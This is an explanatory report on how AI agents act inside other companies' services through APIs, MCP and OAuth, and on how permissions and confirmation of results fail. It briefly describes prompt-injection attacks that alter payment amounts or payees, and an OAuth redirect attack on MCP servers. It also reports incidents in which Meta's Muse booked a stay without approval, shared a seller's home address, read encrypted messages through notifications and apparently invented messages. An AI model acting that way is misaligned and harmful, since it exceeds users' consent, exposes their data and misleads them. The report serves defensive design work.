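# Reliability of AI agents acting in other companies' services: permission, API calls and confirming what happened

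## How an AI agent acts inside another company's service

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing a software tool, calling it and reading the result until the task looks finished. People now give agents tasks that change other companies' records, such as changing a booking, making a payment or sending an email. The agent's developer controls the model and the software around it, but not the airline's booking system or the bank's ledger, and usually can't look inside those systems. The agent therefore has to work out what its action did from the other company's response, which may be wrong, late or missing. As a result, it may pay twice, leave a job half done, or tell its user that a flight has changed when it hasn't.

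### One errand, four companies

Suppose a consultant in Manchester has a meeting with a client in Dublin on Thursday, 10 December. On Monday she writes to her AI assistant: "Move Thursday's meeting to Friday, change my flight to match, fix my calendar and let the client know." Four companies hold the records that have to change. The client booked the meeting through an online scheduling service, the airline has the ticket, and two other companies provide her calendar and email.

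The airline's system doesn't link the ticket to the meeting, and only the agent has information about the whole task. If Friday's flights are full, the scheduling service will still accept the new day, and the email provider will still deliver a message announcing it.

### From the sentence to the record

Take the flight. Along with the consultant's sentence, the model receives a list of the tools it may use, each with a name, a short description and the details it needs. The model can't touch the airline's computers. All it can do is produce text, and a tool call is a piece of that text in a fixed format, one structured request that names a tool and fills in its details:

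```
change_flight(booking: "QX7R2M", flight: "EA214", date: "2026-12-11")
```

The harness, an ordinary program around the model, checks that the model's call is well formed, asks the user for approval if her settings require it, executes the call and returns the result to the model. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, treats models, guardrails, harnesses and tools as separate layers, each with its own security practices. Separating them is just as useful for finding faults, because the harness can garble a request even when the model's decision was sound.

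To reach the airline, the harness uses an API (application programming interface), the interface through which one program asks another company's service to read or change something. Most such requests travel over HTTP, the protocol that also carries web pages. Simplified, this one might look like this:

```
PATCH /bookings/QX7R2M
Authorization: Bearer 7f3a91c2

{"flight": "EA214", "date": "2026-12-11"}
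```

PATCH marks this as a request to change an existing record, and the rest of the top line gives the record's address. The bottom line contains the change. The access token between them is a short-lived credential that shows the airline that the agent may act for this user.

The airline issued that token after the consultant connected her account. She signed in on the airline's own page, read a list of what the assistant wanted to do, and agreed. Each item on the list is a scope, a named permission attached to the token, such as viewing bookings or changing them. The usual standard for this exchange is OAuth, which OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* names as the basis of permissions for the apps that users connect to ChatGPT. With OAuth, the assistant never needs the consultant's airline password, and she can withdraw its access without changing that password. Sealmetrics' *Connected Apps*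 describes a screen where the web-analytics company's customers can see every AI assistant with read-only access to their data and revoke that access.

The assistant has its own permission settings, which are easy to confuse with scopes. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that these settings determine when ChatGPT asks the user before it reads or changes something. They don't expand the access the provider has allowed. Even on the most permissive setting, ChatGPT can't change a flight booking with a token that only covers viewing bookings.

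Once the request arrives, the airline's software checks the token and its scopes, then starts work that the agent can't see. It may look for a seat, calculate the fare difference, charge a card through a payment company, reissue the ticket and release the old seat. Using ideas from database theory, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes booking a flight as a single step for the caller but a workflow of unknown depth for the provider. If something in that workflow times out, say after the card is charged but before the ticket is reissued, the caller can't confirm the outcome.

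The airline's server normally sends back a reply with a status code and a body. The status code is a three-digit number that indicates how the server handled the request. Codes in the 200s indicate success. Codes in the 400s indicate a problem with the request, such as a missing or expired credential (401) or a record that doesn't exist (404), and codes in the 500s indicate a fault on the server's side. The body contains details such as the new flight, the price and a confirmation number. A programmer at the airline decided which code to send in each situation, and HTTP doesn't require a 200 to mean that a passenger has a seat.

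The harness passes the reply to the model as text, often after trimming it. The model interprets the text and either makes the next tool call or tells the consultant that she now flies on Friday. At that point she has only the model's account of the server's reply, and neither she nor the model has looked at the booking record itself. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* tells people who trade assets through a plugin to check the provider's own result or receipt, because neither their approval nor a message from ChatGPT establishes that the provider completed the transaction.

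### The Model Context Protocol

Developers once had to write a separate adapter for each service they wanted an agent to use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard by which services offer tools to agents, removes much of that work. The airline runs an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools with their descriptions. Any compatible harness can connect, fetch the list, pass it to the model and send the model's calls back in a common format. The MCP server usually uses the same API as before.

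In exchange, the developer gives up some control over the tools. Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*, written for companies that connect their services to its Claude models, describes an MCP server as a live API. A company can add, change or remove tools without resubmitting anything to Anthropic, and Claude gets the updated tools the next time it connects. A tool for changing flights may therefore require different details from one day to the next.

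An MCP server also stands between the model and the airline's status codes. MCP has its own marker for a failed call, and the server's developer decides when to set it, so a refusal by the airline can reach the model as a flagged error or as ordinary text. Services can also attach standard labels to their tools, such as one marking a tool that only reads data. Trofimov and Novikov measured the use of these labels across 98,291 tools on the reachable remote servers in the official MCP registry. The labels were common but gave only coarse hints about a call. They could not fully express any of the things an agent's software would need from a service to rule out duplicated or missing payments in general.

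### Agents that work through a screen

Many services offer outsiders no API, or none that covers the job. An agent can then operate the website more or less as a person does. It opens the page in a browser, receives a picture or text version of it, and chooses what to click and type. According to the technology site tbreak, Meta's consumer agent Muse falls back on a browser when a service has no public API, and the user supplies the login. ChatGPT chooses between the two routes by itself, and may use a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the task directly, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

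Preferring an API to the screen is sensible. An API reply has labelled fields and a status code, whereas an agent using a screen has to judge whether "Thanks, we're working on your change" means the ticket has been changed. A redesigned page can also cause the agent to make mistakes. A signed-in browser session tends to let the agent do everything the user could do on the site, while a token may limit it to a single scope. Besides its reach, the screen has the advantage of showing the agent the warnings the company wrote for its human customers, which an API reply may leave out.

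Site owners may not want agents to use their pages at all. Amazon has blocked Muse's attempts to shop there, as TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported. Resy, which takes restaurant bookings, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

### Dots and Muse

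By the end of 2026, agents of this kind are ordinary consumer products. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, and OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September. *1Password wants AI agents to handle logins without ever taking a peek* (Mangalam, 2026) lists both, along with Gemini Spark, among the agents becoming mainstream.

Muse connects to accounts for email, calendars, payments, health, shopping and smart-home devices, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate cloud computer for each user's agent, with a browser and secure storage for credentials that Muse can use but not see. The user can, for example, let Muse read her email but not send it. A separate agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Purchases can go through Stripe's payment service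 Link, which generates a one-time card number. If a service has an API but no ready-made connection, Muse can write the connector itself, according to The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition*.

TechSpot reported that a dot, OpenAI's name for a single agent, likewise has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. When a dot does background research that the user didn't request, it uses read-only tools. Any purchase needs the user's approval. OpenAI first sold Dots with its more expensive subscriptions and extended them to ChatGPT Plus on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price drop on a recently bought television, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees. Ortiz (2026) reported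 in *Dots opens up* that dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager, and that users can watch, stop or redirect background work in a new activity view.

Either product could attempt the consultant's errand, probably with connected apps for the calendar and the email and perhaps a browser for the airline.

### Five things that can come back

Trofimov and Novikov's model of an agent's work separates what happened in the outside world from what the agent's software observed. The flight change either took effect or didn't, but the software can record it as confirmed, failed or unknown. "Unknown" describes the software's knowledge, since the airline's records already show whether the change was made. The agent can act only on what it observes, so it helps to sort replies by what it can see, which gives five cases. A developer who handles them all with one rule, such as "try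 again", will resolve a few of them but eventually buy a customer a duplicate ticket.

An open error is the easiest to handle because the agent can act on the reason given. For example, the airline returns a 403, a refusal, because the token allows the agent to view bookings but not change them. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting apps in ChatGPT* lists what to check when a connected app can't complete an action: whether the app supports it, whether the account has permission, whether the provider approved the right scope, whether a workspace administrator allows it, whether ChatGPT is still waiting for the user, and whether a safety protection stepped in. Different people have to fix these problems, and retrying the same request fixes almost none of them. Errors in the 500s need more care because the airline's software may have done part of the work before it failed.

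A service sometimes returns a success code with visibly unusable content. For example, an agent that requests Friday's events from a calendar service may get a 200 status with a sign-in page in the body, or a list that breaks off in the middle of an entry. Ordinary code in the harness can catch this by checking the reply against the expected format before passing it to the model, which might otherwise fill the gap with a guess. The agent can repeat a request that only reads data. If the request was meant to change something, the change may have gone through despite the garbled reply, so the agent should check the record before trying again.

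A format check cannot catch a reply that has a success code and plausible but wrong content. Suppose the calendar tool reads from an outdated copy of the consultant's data. It returns a valid reply showing Friday as empty, although a colleague added a meeting to that day at lunchtime. This is a silent failure, a reply marked as successful although the service did not do or answer what was asked. OpenAI's troubleshooting page mentions a similar problem, in which an app that relies on synced data may fail to find information because the first indexing is still under way. Nothing in the reply reveals the error, so the agent has to check it through a second query by another route or against something it already has good reason to believe.

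Sometimes no reply arrives at all, and the harness stops waiting without establishing whether the service carried out the request. Two complaints on OpenAI's developer forum, both about older ways of connecting services to ChatGPT, illustrate how this can happen whether or not the request reached the service. In *An error occurred while executing the plugin*, a developer reported that ChatGPT hung for over a minute and then failed, and that no request had reached the server. In *All plugins not working*, developers reported that ChatGPT hung after their plugins had returned data. These are anecdotes, but if the calls had been payments for a flight, both users would have seen a stalled assistant, and only the second would have been charged. Sending the request again would be right for the first user but could charge the second twice. The agent needs either a way to check whether the original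 request was carried out or a request that the airline will carry out only once, however many times it arrives.

A service can accept a request and later fail to carry it out. The email provider accepts the message to the client and returns a success code, but an hour later the client's mail server rejects the message and the consultant receives a bounce notice. HTTP has a status code, 202 Accepted, for requests that have been accepted but not completed, which an airline might send while the new ticket waits in a queue. Because the reply was accurate when it arrived, inspecting it more closely won't reveal a later failure. The agent has to check again later, and until then it can truthfully tell the consultant only that it has requested the change.

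## Giving an agent permission that fits the task

The airline won't let the assistant change the consultant's booking without evidence that she wants it to. That evidence is usually an OAuth token, and how she grants it determines how much the airline can check afterwards.

### The OAuth grant, step by step

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a harness gets authorization to use an MCP server over the internet. If the airline runs one, the harness first requests the booking without a token. The server refuses with a 401 error and directs the harness to the airline's authorization server, which signs customers in and issues tokens. The harness needs a client ID there, which the airline stores with the redirect addresses where it may send customers after they sign in. A developer can register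 these details in advance. Registering every assistant and desktop app by hand would take too long, so many MCP servers also accept dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar program register itself on the spot.

The harness then opens the airline's sign-in page in the consultant's browser, with a request along these lines:

```
client_id:      assistant-42
redirect_uri:   the assistant's own callback page
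scope:          bookings.read bookings.change
state:          k81xq
code_challenge: 9Fz0Lw
```

The airline checks the redirect address against the registered one and asks her to sign in. It then shows a consent screen that lists the two scopes as "View your bookings" and "Change your bookings". If she agrees, her browser returns to the callback page with an authorization code and the same `state` value. The harness compares that value with the one it sent, so that an attacker can't substitute the result of a different sign-in.

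The harness now exchanges the code for an access token. An assistant on a laptop can't reliably keep its own long-term password secret, so PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) ties the exchange to the original request. The harness generates a random secret, sends only a value derived from it at the start (the `code_challenge` above), and sends the secret itself when it exchanges the code. Someone who intercepts only the code can't use it. The airline should also accept each code only once. The harness then attaches the token to every request until the token expires.

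An access token is typically a bearer token, so the airline honours it no matter who presents it. The airline has no record of what the consultant asked her assistant to do.

### A scope covers a kind of action

Suppose she now asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice for £480. The bank can ask her whether the assistant may make payments, but an ordinary scope can't limit that permission to a single payment of £480 to this supplier. If she agrees, the assistant's token would also be valid for a payment of £4,800, a payment to a stranger or a second payment of £480.

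In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a gap between operators and operations. A scope names an operator, such as "transfer", but not the operands, such as $100 and Bob. They simulated calls that kept the permitted operator but changed the amount or the recipient, and OAuth's check allowed all of them. An agent might make such a call because its model misread a decimal point, or because of a prompt injection, an instruction that someone has hidden in text the agent reads, which could be the invoice itself.

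Narrower scopes solve only part of the problem. A bank could offer "transfer up to £500", but it would need a separate scope for every combination of payee, amount and date that its customers might want. Some values also aren't known when the user consents. If she asks the agent to pay a quarter of her card balance, the agent must look up the balance before the amount is known. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a grant include details such as an amount and a payee, which would suit a single known invoice. For a task with several steps, as Sharma and colleagues point out, each call would need its own grant, so the user would again have to confirm them one by one.

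They also distinguish authorisation from spending limits. A $500 limit keeps an agent from spending $600, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

### Authorising the task itself

Sharma and colleagues propose that services check each call against the user's request. For example, a user of their system, PAuth, might want to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the card balance is over $1,000. She digitally signs the text of the task so the agent can't alter it, and software alongside the agent sends the signed text to both banks.

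At Chase, a language model translates the sentence into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary code then strips out everything that doesn't affect the transfer. The remainder, which the paper calls a slice, is a description of the one call that Chase should expect:

```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an "envelope", which combines the number with a record of the query that produced it and Citi's digital signature. The agent includes the envelope in its transfer request to Chase. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that $1,200 is more than $1,000, and divides the balance by four to get $300. It then allows a $300 payment to the Citi card without asking the user. If a prompt injection makes the agent request $301, or try to send the $300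 to somebody called John, Chase asks the user about that exact transfer.

The supplier's invoice is harder to handle because "Pay this invoice" contains no amount and the bank's model can't work one out. PAuth marks the amount as undetermined, so no actual payment matches it and the bank asks the user. The agent can avoid that prompt by reading the invoice first and rewriting the task as "pay £480 to this account", with the new details highlighted for the user to check and sign. Either way, she has to look at the amount and the payee once. If she doesn't notice that the invoice is forged, PAuth will let the payment through.

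Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in simulated banking, messaging, office, travel and shopping services. Most of the tasks were adapted from AgentDojo, a test suite for agent security. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without prompting the user, and all 100 did once the researchers had filled in missing details. The researchers also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, and PAuth stopped all of them.

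The perfect score mostly reflects how well the models translated clear sentences, because an exact comparison with a correct slice rejects every other value. The paper argues that even a translation error would nearly always cause an unnecessary prompt, since a wrong rule would match a wrong call only by coincidence. That is plausible for random errors, but if the agent's model and the bank's model misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, the wrong call would match the wrong rule. The tests can't show how often this would happen, because the paper assumes the task is unambiguous.

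The larger obstacle is that PAuth requires each service to run a language model on every task, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 each time in the tests. Each service also has to sign the data it returns and verify signatures from other companies. Citi and Chase would have to agree on this before either could check the payment. Every service involved also sees the text of the task, so the consultant's airline would read about her client meeting. PAuth doesn't stop data from changing during a task, so the banks have to deal with any change in the card balance between the lookup and the payment themselves.

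For websites that won't make these changes, the paper suggests a trusted proxy that holds the OAuth tokens, checks each call against the task and forwards only the ones that match. The user then depends on the proxy working correctly, but a developer could build it without the airline's cooperation.

### Sign-in on real MCP servers

Many services that agents can reach don't yet handle an ordinary OAuth grant safely. Zhou and colleagues used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. Of these, 7,973 responded correctly to the protocol's opening message. Among those that responded correctly, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,312 used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth.

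The 40% figure somewhat overstates the danger, because most of the open servers the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, which the owner meant for internal use, with more than 5,000 records of names, addresses and phone numbers.

They then examined OAuth in detail on 119 servers and found 325 flaws, at least one on each server. They confirmed every flaw by hand and discarded 54 false alarms from their detection tool. They considered only servers that advertised dynamic registration, because they could test those without arranging access to each one, and then removed duplicates, servers that didn't work and those behind company access controls. The 119 therefore aren't a random sample of the 2,428. Since the most common flaw concerned dynamic registration, servers without it could well have fewer flaws.

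That flaw affected 114 of the 119 servers. Their registration systems accepted any redirect address from anyone, so an attacker could register a client that redirects to the attacker's own website, then send the victim a sign-in link. When the victim agrees on the service's real sign-in page, the service sends the authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the request and has the secret. The best remaining protection is a consent screen that shows where the code will go, but 72 of the servers didn't display it properly.

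Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, cites a much bleaker result from the security company Knostic, which scanned about 2,000 MCP servers in 2025 and found that none had authentication. The two scans may have sampled different servers, and the protocol was also changing. Its first version, from November 2024, didn't require authentication, and in March 2025 OAuth became the required framework for servers reached over the web. The count by Zhou and colleagues is the better guide because they describe how they found the servers and checked a sample of 100 by hand, only one of which wasn't an MCP server.

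### When one agent passes the work on

The consultant's assistant might hand the flight change to another AI model that acts as a specialist travel agent, which then calls the airline's MCP server. The server may use a second token to reach the booking system. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found that 81 passed access on to another service in this way.

The airline at the end of the chain may have no record of how the request began. Prakash argues that an OAuth token identifies the last caller but not the agents that passed the authority along. When one agent exchanges its token for another, the new token carries no history of the original authorisation. The assistant also cannot narrow its own token before handing it over, because only the authorization server can reduce the scopes. If the consultant let her assistant view and change all her bookings, the travel agent may get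 the same power. But Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe OAuth's token exchange as a way to represent delegation, so a service that uses it carefully may be able to record more than Prakash suggests.

Prakash's alternative is a token made up of signed blocks. The user or her system signs the first, which sets the scopes, a budget, an expiry time and a limit on the number of handovers between agents. Each agent that hands over the task adds a block that names the next agent, states the purpose and may narrow the permissions. A block that widens them fails verification. In Prakash's tests, the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks and verified a chain of five handovers in less than a millisecond. However, Prakash designed both the system and the attacks, and the consultant would benefit only if the airline accepted the new kind of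 token.

An agent can also gain permissions from what a call returns. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent allowed to spend twenty dollars on one read-only cloud computer. The purchase passes every check, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential that lets the agent do far more than the user intended. Refunding the purchase wouldn't necessarily cancel the credential. They propose that software outside the agent hold anything newly acquired until the software has checked what powers come with the acquisition. A developer can apply the same rule on a small scale by having the harness store returned keys and passwords where the model can't use them.

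### What employees reported about Muse

Meta's Muse has given the public its first detailed look at how these permissions work in practice in a mass-market agent. When Muse launched, Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose personal AI agent set to impact travel* reported that the agent would ask for approval before sending any email or confirming a purchase. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts in which Meta employees complained about the agent. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of posts at more than two dozen.

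One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. It is unclear from this single account whether the approval step failed, was missing from the version the employee was using, or treated an earlier, vaguer instruction as approval. A developer would need to know which, because each problem requires a different fix.

Other employees received messages that seemed meant for someone else, about a childcare request they hadn't made, product orders they hadn't placed and bank balances that weren't theirs. One employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it added balances for two accounts. He wrote that he had never discussed banking with it and feared he was seeing another person's information. Reuters couldn't establish whether the details were real or invented. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that built-in prompts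 push Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it appeared to be making up messages in response. In *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, Ma (2026) treats it as confirmed that Muse invented the messages. If that is right, no data leaked in those cases, but users couldn't tell that from the messages. Invented messages also wouldn't explain a real Airbnb booking.

The evidence is firmer for a complaint about Signal, the encrypted messaging service. An employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's Signal message, although she hadn't given it access to other apps. According to Constantin, Reuters reproduced the access with help from Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications. Muse could also read them on a Mac, through screenshots and the accessibility features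 that Apple provides, but not on an iPhone.

Meta called the incidents isolated and said that many were hallucinations it had since fixed. A spokesperson told Reuters that employees test different versions of Muse from the public one, and that Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications. One employee had found that permission switched on by default. Both could be true if the test version behaved differently. Someone who agrees to "notification access" may not realise that it includes the text of their encrypted messages. Reuters concluded that Meta interprets its users' permissions broadly (quoted on social media by Waldvogel, 2026).

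The same problem led to an earlier dispute in September, when a Toronto man, Matt Robb, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived, wrongly replied that Robb was there. The buyer left after about 20 minutes. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report, for which the newspaper reviewed the messages, so the account of the exchange doesn't rest on Robb's word alone. It is less clear what he had authorised. He said he had entered his address as the pickup location but never allowed Muse to share it. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), a standing setting for Marketplace messages let Muse reply, while Robb expected to approve any visit. The setting covered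 replies as a type of action, and one of those replies contained his address.

### The user's permission and the service's

A user can consent to something that the service refuses to allow. For example, Ma reported that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has said the bank won't let agents into customers' accounts to act for them. An OAuth token normally shows that both the user and the service have agreed, because the user approves the access and the service issues the token. An agent that signs in to a website with the user's password has only the user's permission.

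Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users, has tested whether the user's agreement is enough for an agent to act on another company's site. The dispute began in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). In March 2026 a court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's platform (PYMNTS, 2026, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that ban on 4 August, finding that Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, is the one visiting the site through the agent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses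 injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). By 21 September Amazon had filed an amended complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Two months later Ma still described Amazon as fighting to keep Perplexity's agents out.

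Perplexity has won an early ruling on one legal claim in one part of the United States. The ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to make its shop work for agents, and Amazon was blocking Muse weeks later. If a developer relies on the ruling, their agent could still fail at the checkout, or a user could lose her account. It is safer to check which services accept agents before offering to use them, and to have the agent tell the user plainly when a site blocks it.

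### How often to ask

A developer building an agent now will mostly have to work with ordinary OAuth tokens. The simplest precaution is to request few scopes and add more when a task needs them. The consultant's assistant can start with permission to view bookings and ask for permission to change them when she first wants a change. She then has to go through the consent screen a second time, and if the need arises at night while the agent is working alone, the job is delayed until she can approve the request in the morning. Some services offer only broad scopes, so the harness has to block the calls that the developer doesn't want.

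Separate credentials for reading and writing let the agent do most of its work unattended. The harness uses the read-only token to search and compare, and the write token only to make changes the user has approved. OpenAI's Dots similarly limit unrequested background research to read-only tools. The interruption is small, perhaps one extra consent when the user connects the account. Read-only access can still do harm. For example, Muse brought up a private Signal message just by reading notifications.

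With a spending limit, the agent interrupts the user only when a purchase would exceed it. Limits work best when they're set for the task. If the airline quotes £35 for a flight change, a £40 limit leaves room for a small price rise, whereas a general limit of £500 would also let the agent buy a new ticket. Spending limits don't prevent mistakes that involve no money, such as giving someone's address to a stranger.

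Requiring approval before irreversible acts catches more mistakes but interrupts the user more. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* reported that the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab had to scramble to stop an agent from deleting her inbox. She wouldn't have had to rush if the harness had held the first deletion until she approved it. But asking about every call soon defeats the purpose. Sharma and colleagues argue that people who face a stream of such prompts turn on automatic approval. Of the 100 tasks they tested, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five.

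The consultant's errand might reasonably produce two prompts:

| Step | If it goes wrong | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read the booking, the calendar and Friday's flights | Private details could end up in the wrong place | Read-only tokens, no prompt |
| Move the meeting and email the client | The client may already have changed plans | First prompt, showing the new time and the message |
| Change the flight | She pays a fare difference and may lose her old seat | Second prompt, showing the flight, date and price |
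| Update her own calendar | She can change it back | Write token, no prompt |

The agent could ask about both changes in a single prompt if it finds the flight and drafts the email first. She would then see the whole plan at once, but the agent would have to ask again if the fare rose before it booked.

The harness should build these prompts from the tool call itself, because the model's summary may be wrong. Each prompt should give the consultant specific details to check, such as "Change booking QX7R2M to flight EA214 on 11 December for £35", rather than ask "Allow the assistant to manage your trip?" The harness should tie her approval to those details and refuse the call if the model changes any of them. This is a modest version of the proxy that Sharma and colleagues describe, and the developer can build it without waiting for the airline.

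## Keeping permission working during long tasks

An agent can usually move one meeting and one flight before any of its access tokens expires, but a job that takes all afternoon or restarts every morning will outlast some of them. The harness then has to renew the agent's permission during the work, preferably without disturbing the user, and detect when only the user can restore it.

### The life of a token

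When the consultant connects an account, the authorization server sends the harness a reply along these lines:

```
access_token:   mK31c
expires_in:     3600
refresh_token:  tR80z
```

This access token lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for bearer tokens, recommends a lifetime of an hour or less to limit the harm from a stolen token. The refresh token lasts longer. The harness sends it only to the authorization server, which returns a new access token without involving the user.

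Many servers also replace the refresh token each time it is used, a practice known as rotation, so each token works only once. If one arrives a second time, the server can't determine whether a thief or the rightful program sent it, so it revokes the current refresh token and the user has to sign in again. The IETF, OAuth's standards body, says in its security guidance that servers must either rotate refresh tokens or tie each one cryptographically to a single copy of the program. This requirement applies to programs that can't keep a long-term secret, such as an assistant on a laptop.

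Refresh tokens can also expire through disuse or age. According to Buildkite's *Remote MCP Server sessions refresh automatically and add a redirect confirmation step*, the software-building service's access tokens last an hour and its refresh tokens last up to 30 days with continued use. The refresh tokens previously lasted a fixed seven days, so even an agent in regular use needed a new sign-in every week. A server may also revoke refresh tokens after a password change or a logout.

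Users can also withdraw their consent, though this doesn't always take effect immediately. Some services check only an access token's signature and expiry time, so the agent may keep working for up to an hour after the user disconnects it, until it next tries to refresh the token. When the service refuses the refresh, the harness shouldn't bypass that refusal by, for example, signing in through a browser with a saved password.

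### Which errors the harness can repair

Jones and Hardt pair the 401 and 403 status codes with short error labels. If the label is `invalid_token` (401, credential not accepted), the harness may get a new token and try again. If it is `insufficient_scope` (403, request not permitted), the reply may include the scope the request needs.

Refreshing the access token normally won't fix a 403 error, because the IETF's guidance requires a refresh token to stay within the scopes the user agreed to. Asking the user to agree to more scopes won't always help either. If the consultant's own account can view invoices but not approve them, someone at her company has to change her role.

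| What the harness sees | Likely cause | Can it recover without the user? |
|---|---|---|
| 401, then a successful refresh | The access token expired | Yes |
| 401 again after a successful refresh | Requests still carry the old token | Usually, by reloading the connection |
| 401 with no refresh token stored | The server never issued one | No |
| `invalid_grant` when refreshing | The refresh token has expired, been used already or lost its consent | No |
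| 403 with `insufficient_scope` | The user hasn't granted that scope | No |
| An error in the 500s when refreshing | The authorization server has a fault | Usually, by waiting |

The last row matters because a poorly designed harness may delete a good refresh token during an outage. *fix(cloudflare): Stabilize MCP OAuth refresh reuse*, a code change for the MCP server of the error-tracking company Sentry, guards against this by treating a token as definitely invalid only after an error in the 400s.

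### Connections that fail after an hour

Workato's *Microsoft Graph API disconnects after one hour* describes a connection to Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365, that stops working when its first access token expires. This happens because the original request didn't include the `offline_access` scope, without which Microsoft doesn't return a refresh token. Adding the scope and reconnecting fixes the problem.

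The `offline_access` scope comes from OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth. Plain OAuth gives a program no standard way to request a refresh token, and the authorization server decides whether to issue one. In the proposal *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance* (SEP-2207), Dawson (2026) observed that major MCP harnesses, including Cursor, Claude and VS Code, weren't requesting `offline_access` because they had no information about whether a given server supported it. The fault is easy to miss in a demonstration because, as Dawson's company Arcade.dev points out, the connection works on the first day and breaks when the user opens her laptop the next morning.

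The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 adopted the guidance. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a harness seeking refresh tokens should declare that it can use them, and may add `offline_access` if the authorization server lists that scope. It must not assume it will get one, so it can check and record whether the first reply includes a refresh token. MCP servers shouldn't list `offline_access` among the scopes a request needs, since no tool call depends on a refresh token.

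Requesting `offline_access` doesn't help if the harness never uses the refresh token. In April 2026 a developer using Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, reported that every MCP call failed with a 401 once the access token expired, even though the connection requested `offline_access` and had a refresh URL (wwilcz, 2026, *New AI Foundry not sending refresh tokens to MCP*). A second developer saw the same fault on two connections, where users had to consent again every 60 to 90 minutes. That developer concluded that Foundry stored the refresh token but never used it, though neither developer could see inside Foundry to check. Microsoft hadn't replied or announced a fix in the thread. Microsoft's *Set up authentication for Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools* tells developers that users need to consent only once, although its troubleshooting advice says they may have to consent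 again if a refresh token is revoked.

A June report about Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product for building agents, provides better evidence. In *Copilot Studio MCP Server with Manual OAuth 2.0 prompts re-authentication*, Farina Busetto (2026) checked the logs of the server that issued the tokens and found no refresh request from Copilot Studio when the token expired. Claude and VS Code refreshed their tokens through the same address without prompting the user, so a fault in the server is unlikely. A Microsoft moderator found no documented setting for automatic refresh, and the exchange ended without a fix.

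### A new token that nobody uses

Forum reports about Cursor, an AI code editor, show that different faults can lead to the same request to sign in again. In January 2026, *Cursor does not refresh OAuth tokens for MCP Servers* (2026) described tools in version 2.4.7 failing about 15 minutes after sign-in. In March, Cursor staff acknowledged in *MCP PKCE oAuth flow is not using refresh token* (2026) that the editor still didn't reliably use its refresh token, despite an earlier partial fix. Users can also misidentify the cause. One person in that thread blamed a later version for a failed sign-in but eventually found a mistake in their own OAuth setup.

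By May the refresh itself worked. In *Cursor does not refresh OAuth access tokens for MCP Servers* (2026), a user of version 3.4.17 posted a log showing a successful refresh roughly every five minutes, matching the token's lifetime. Tool calls still carried the expired token and failed with a 401 error. Staff confirmed that the open connection wasn't picking up the new token and suggested switching the MCP server off and on. They later wrote that a planned redesign should solve the problem, but the thread contains no confirmed fix.

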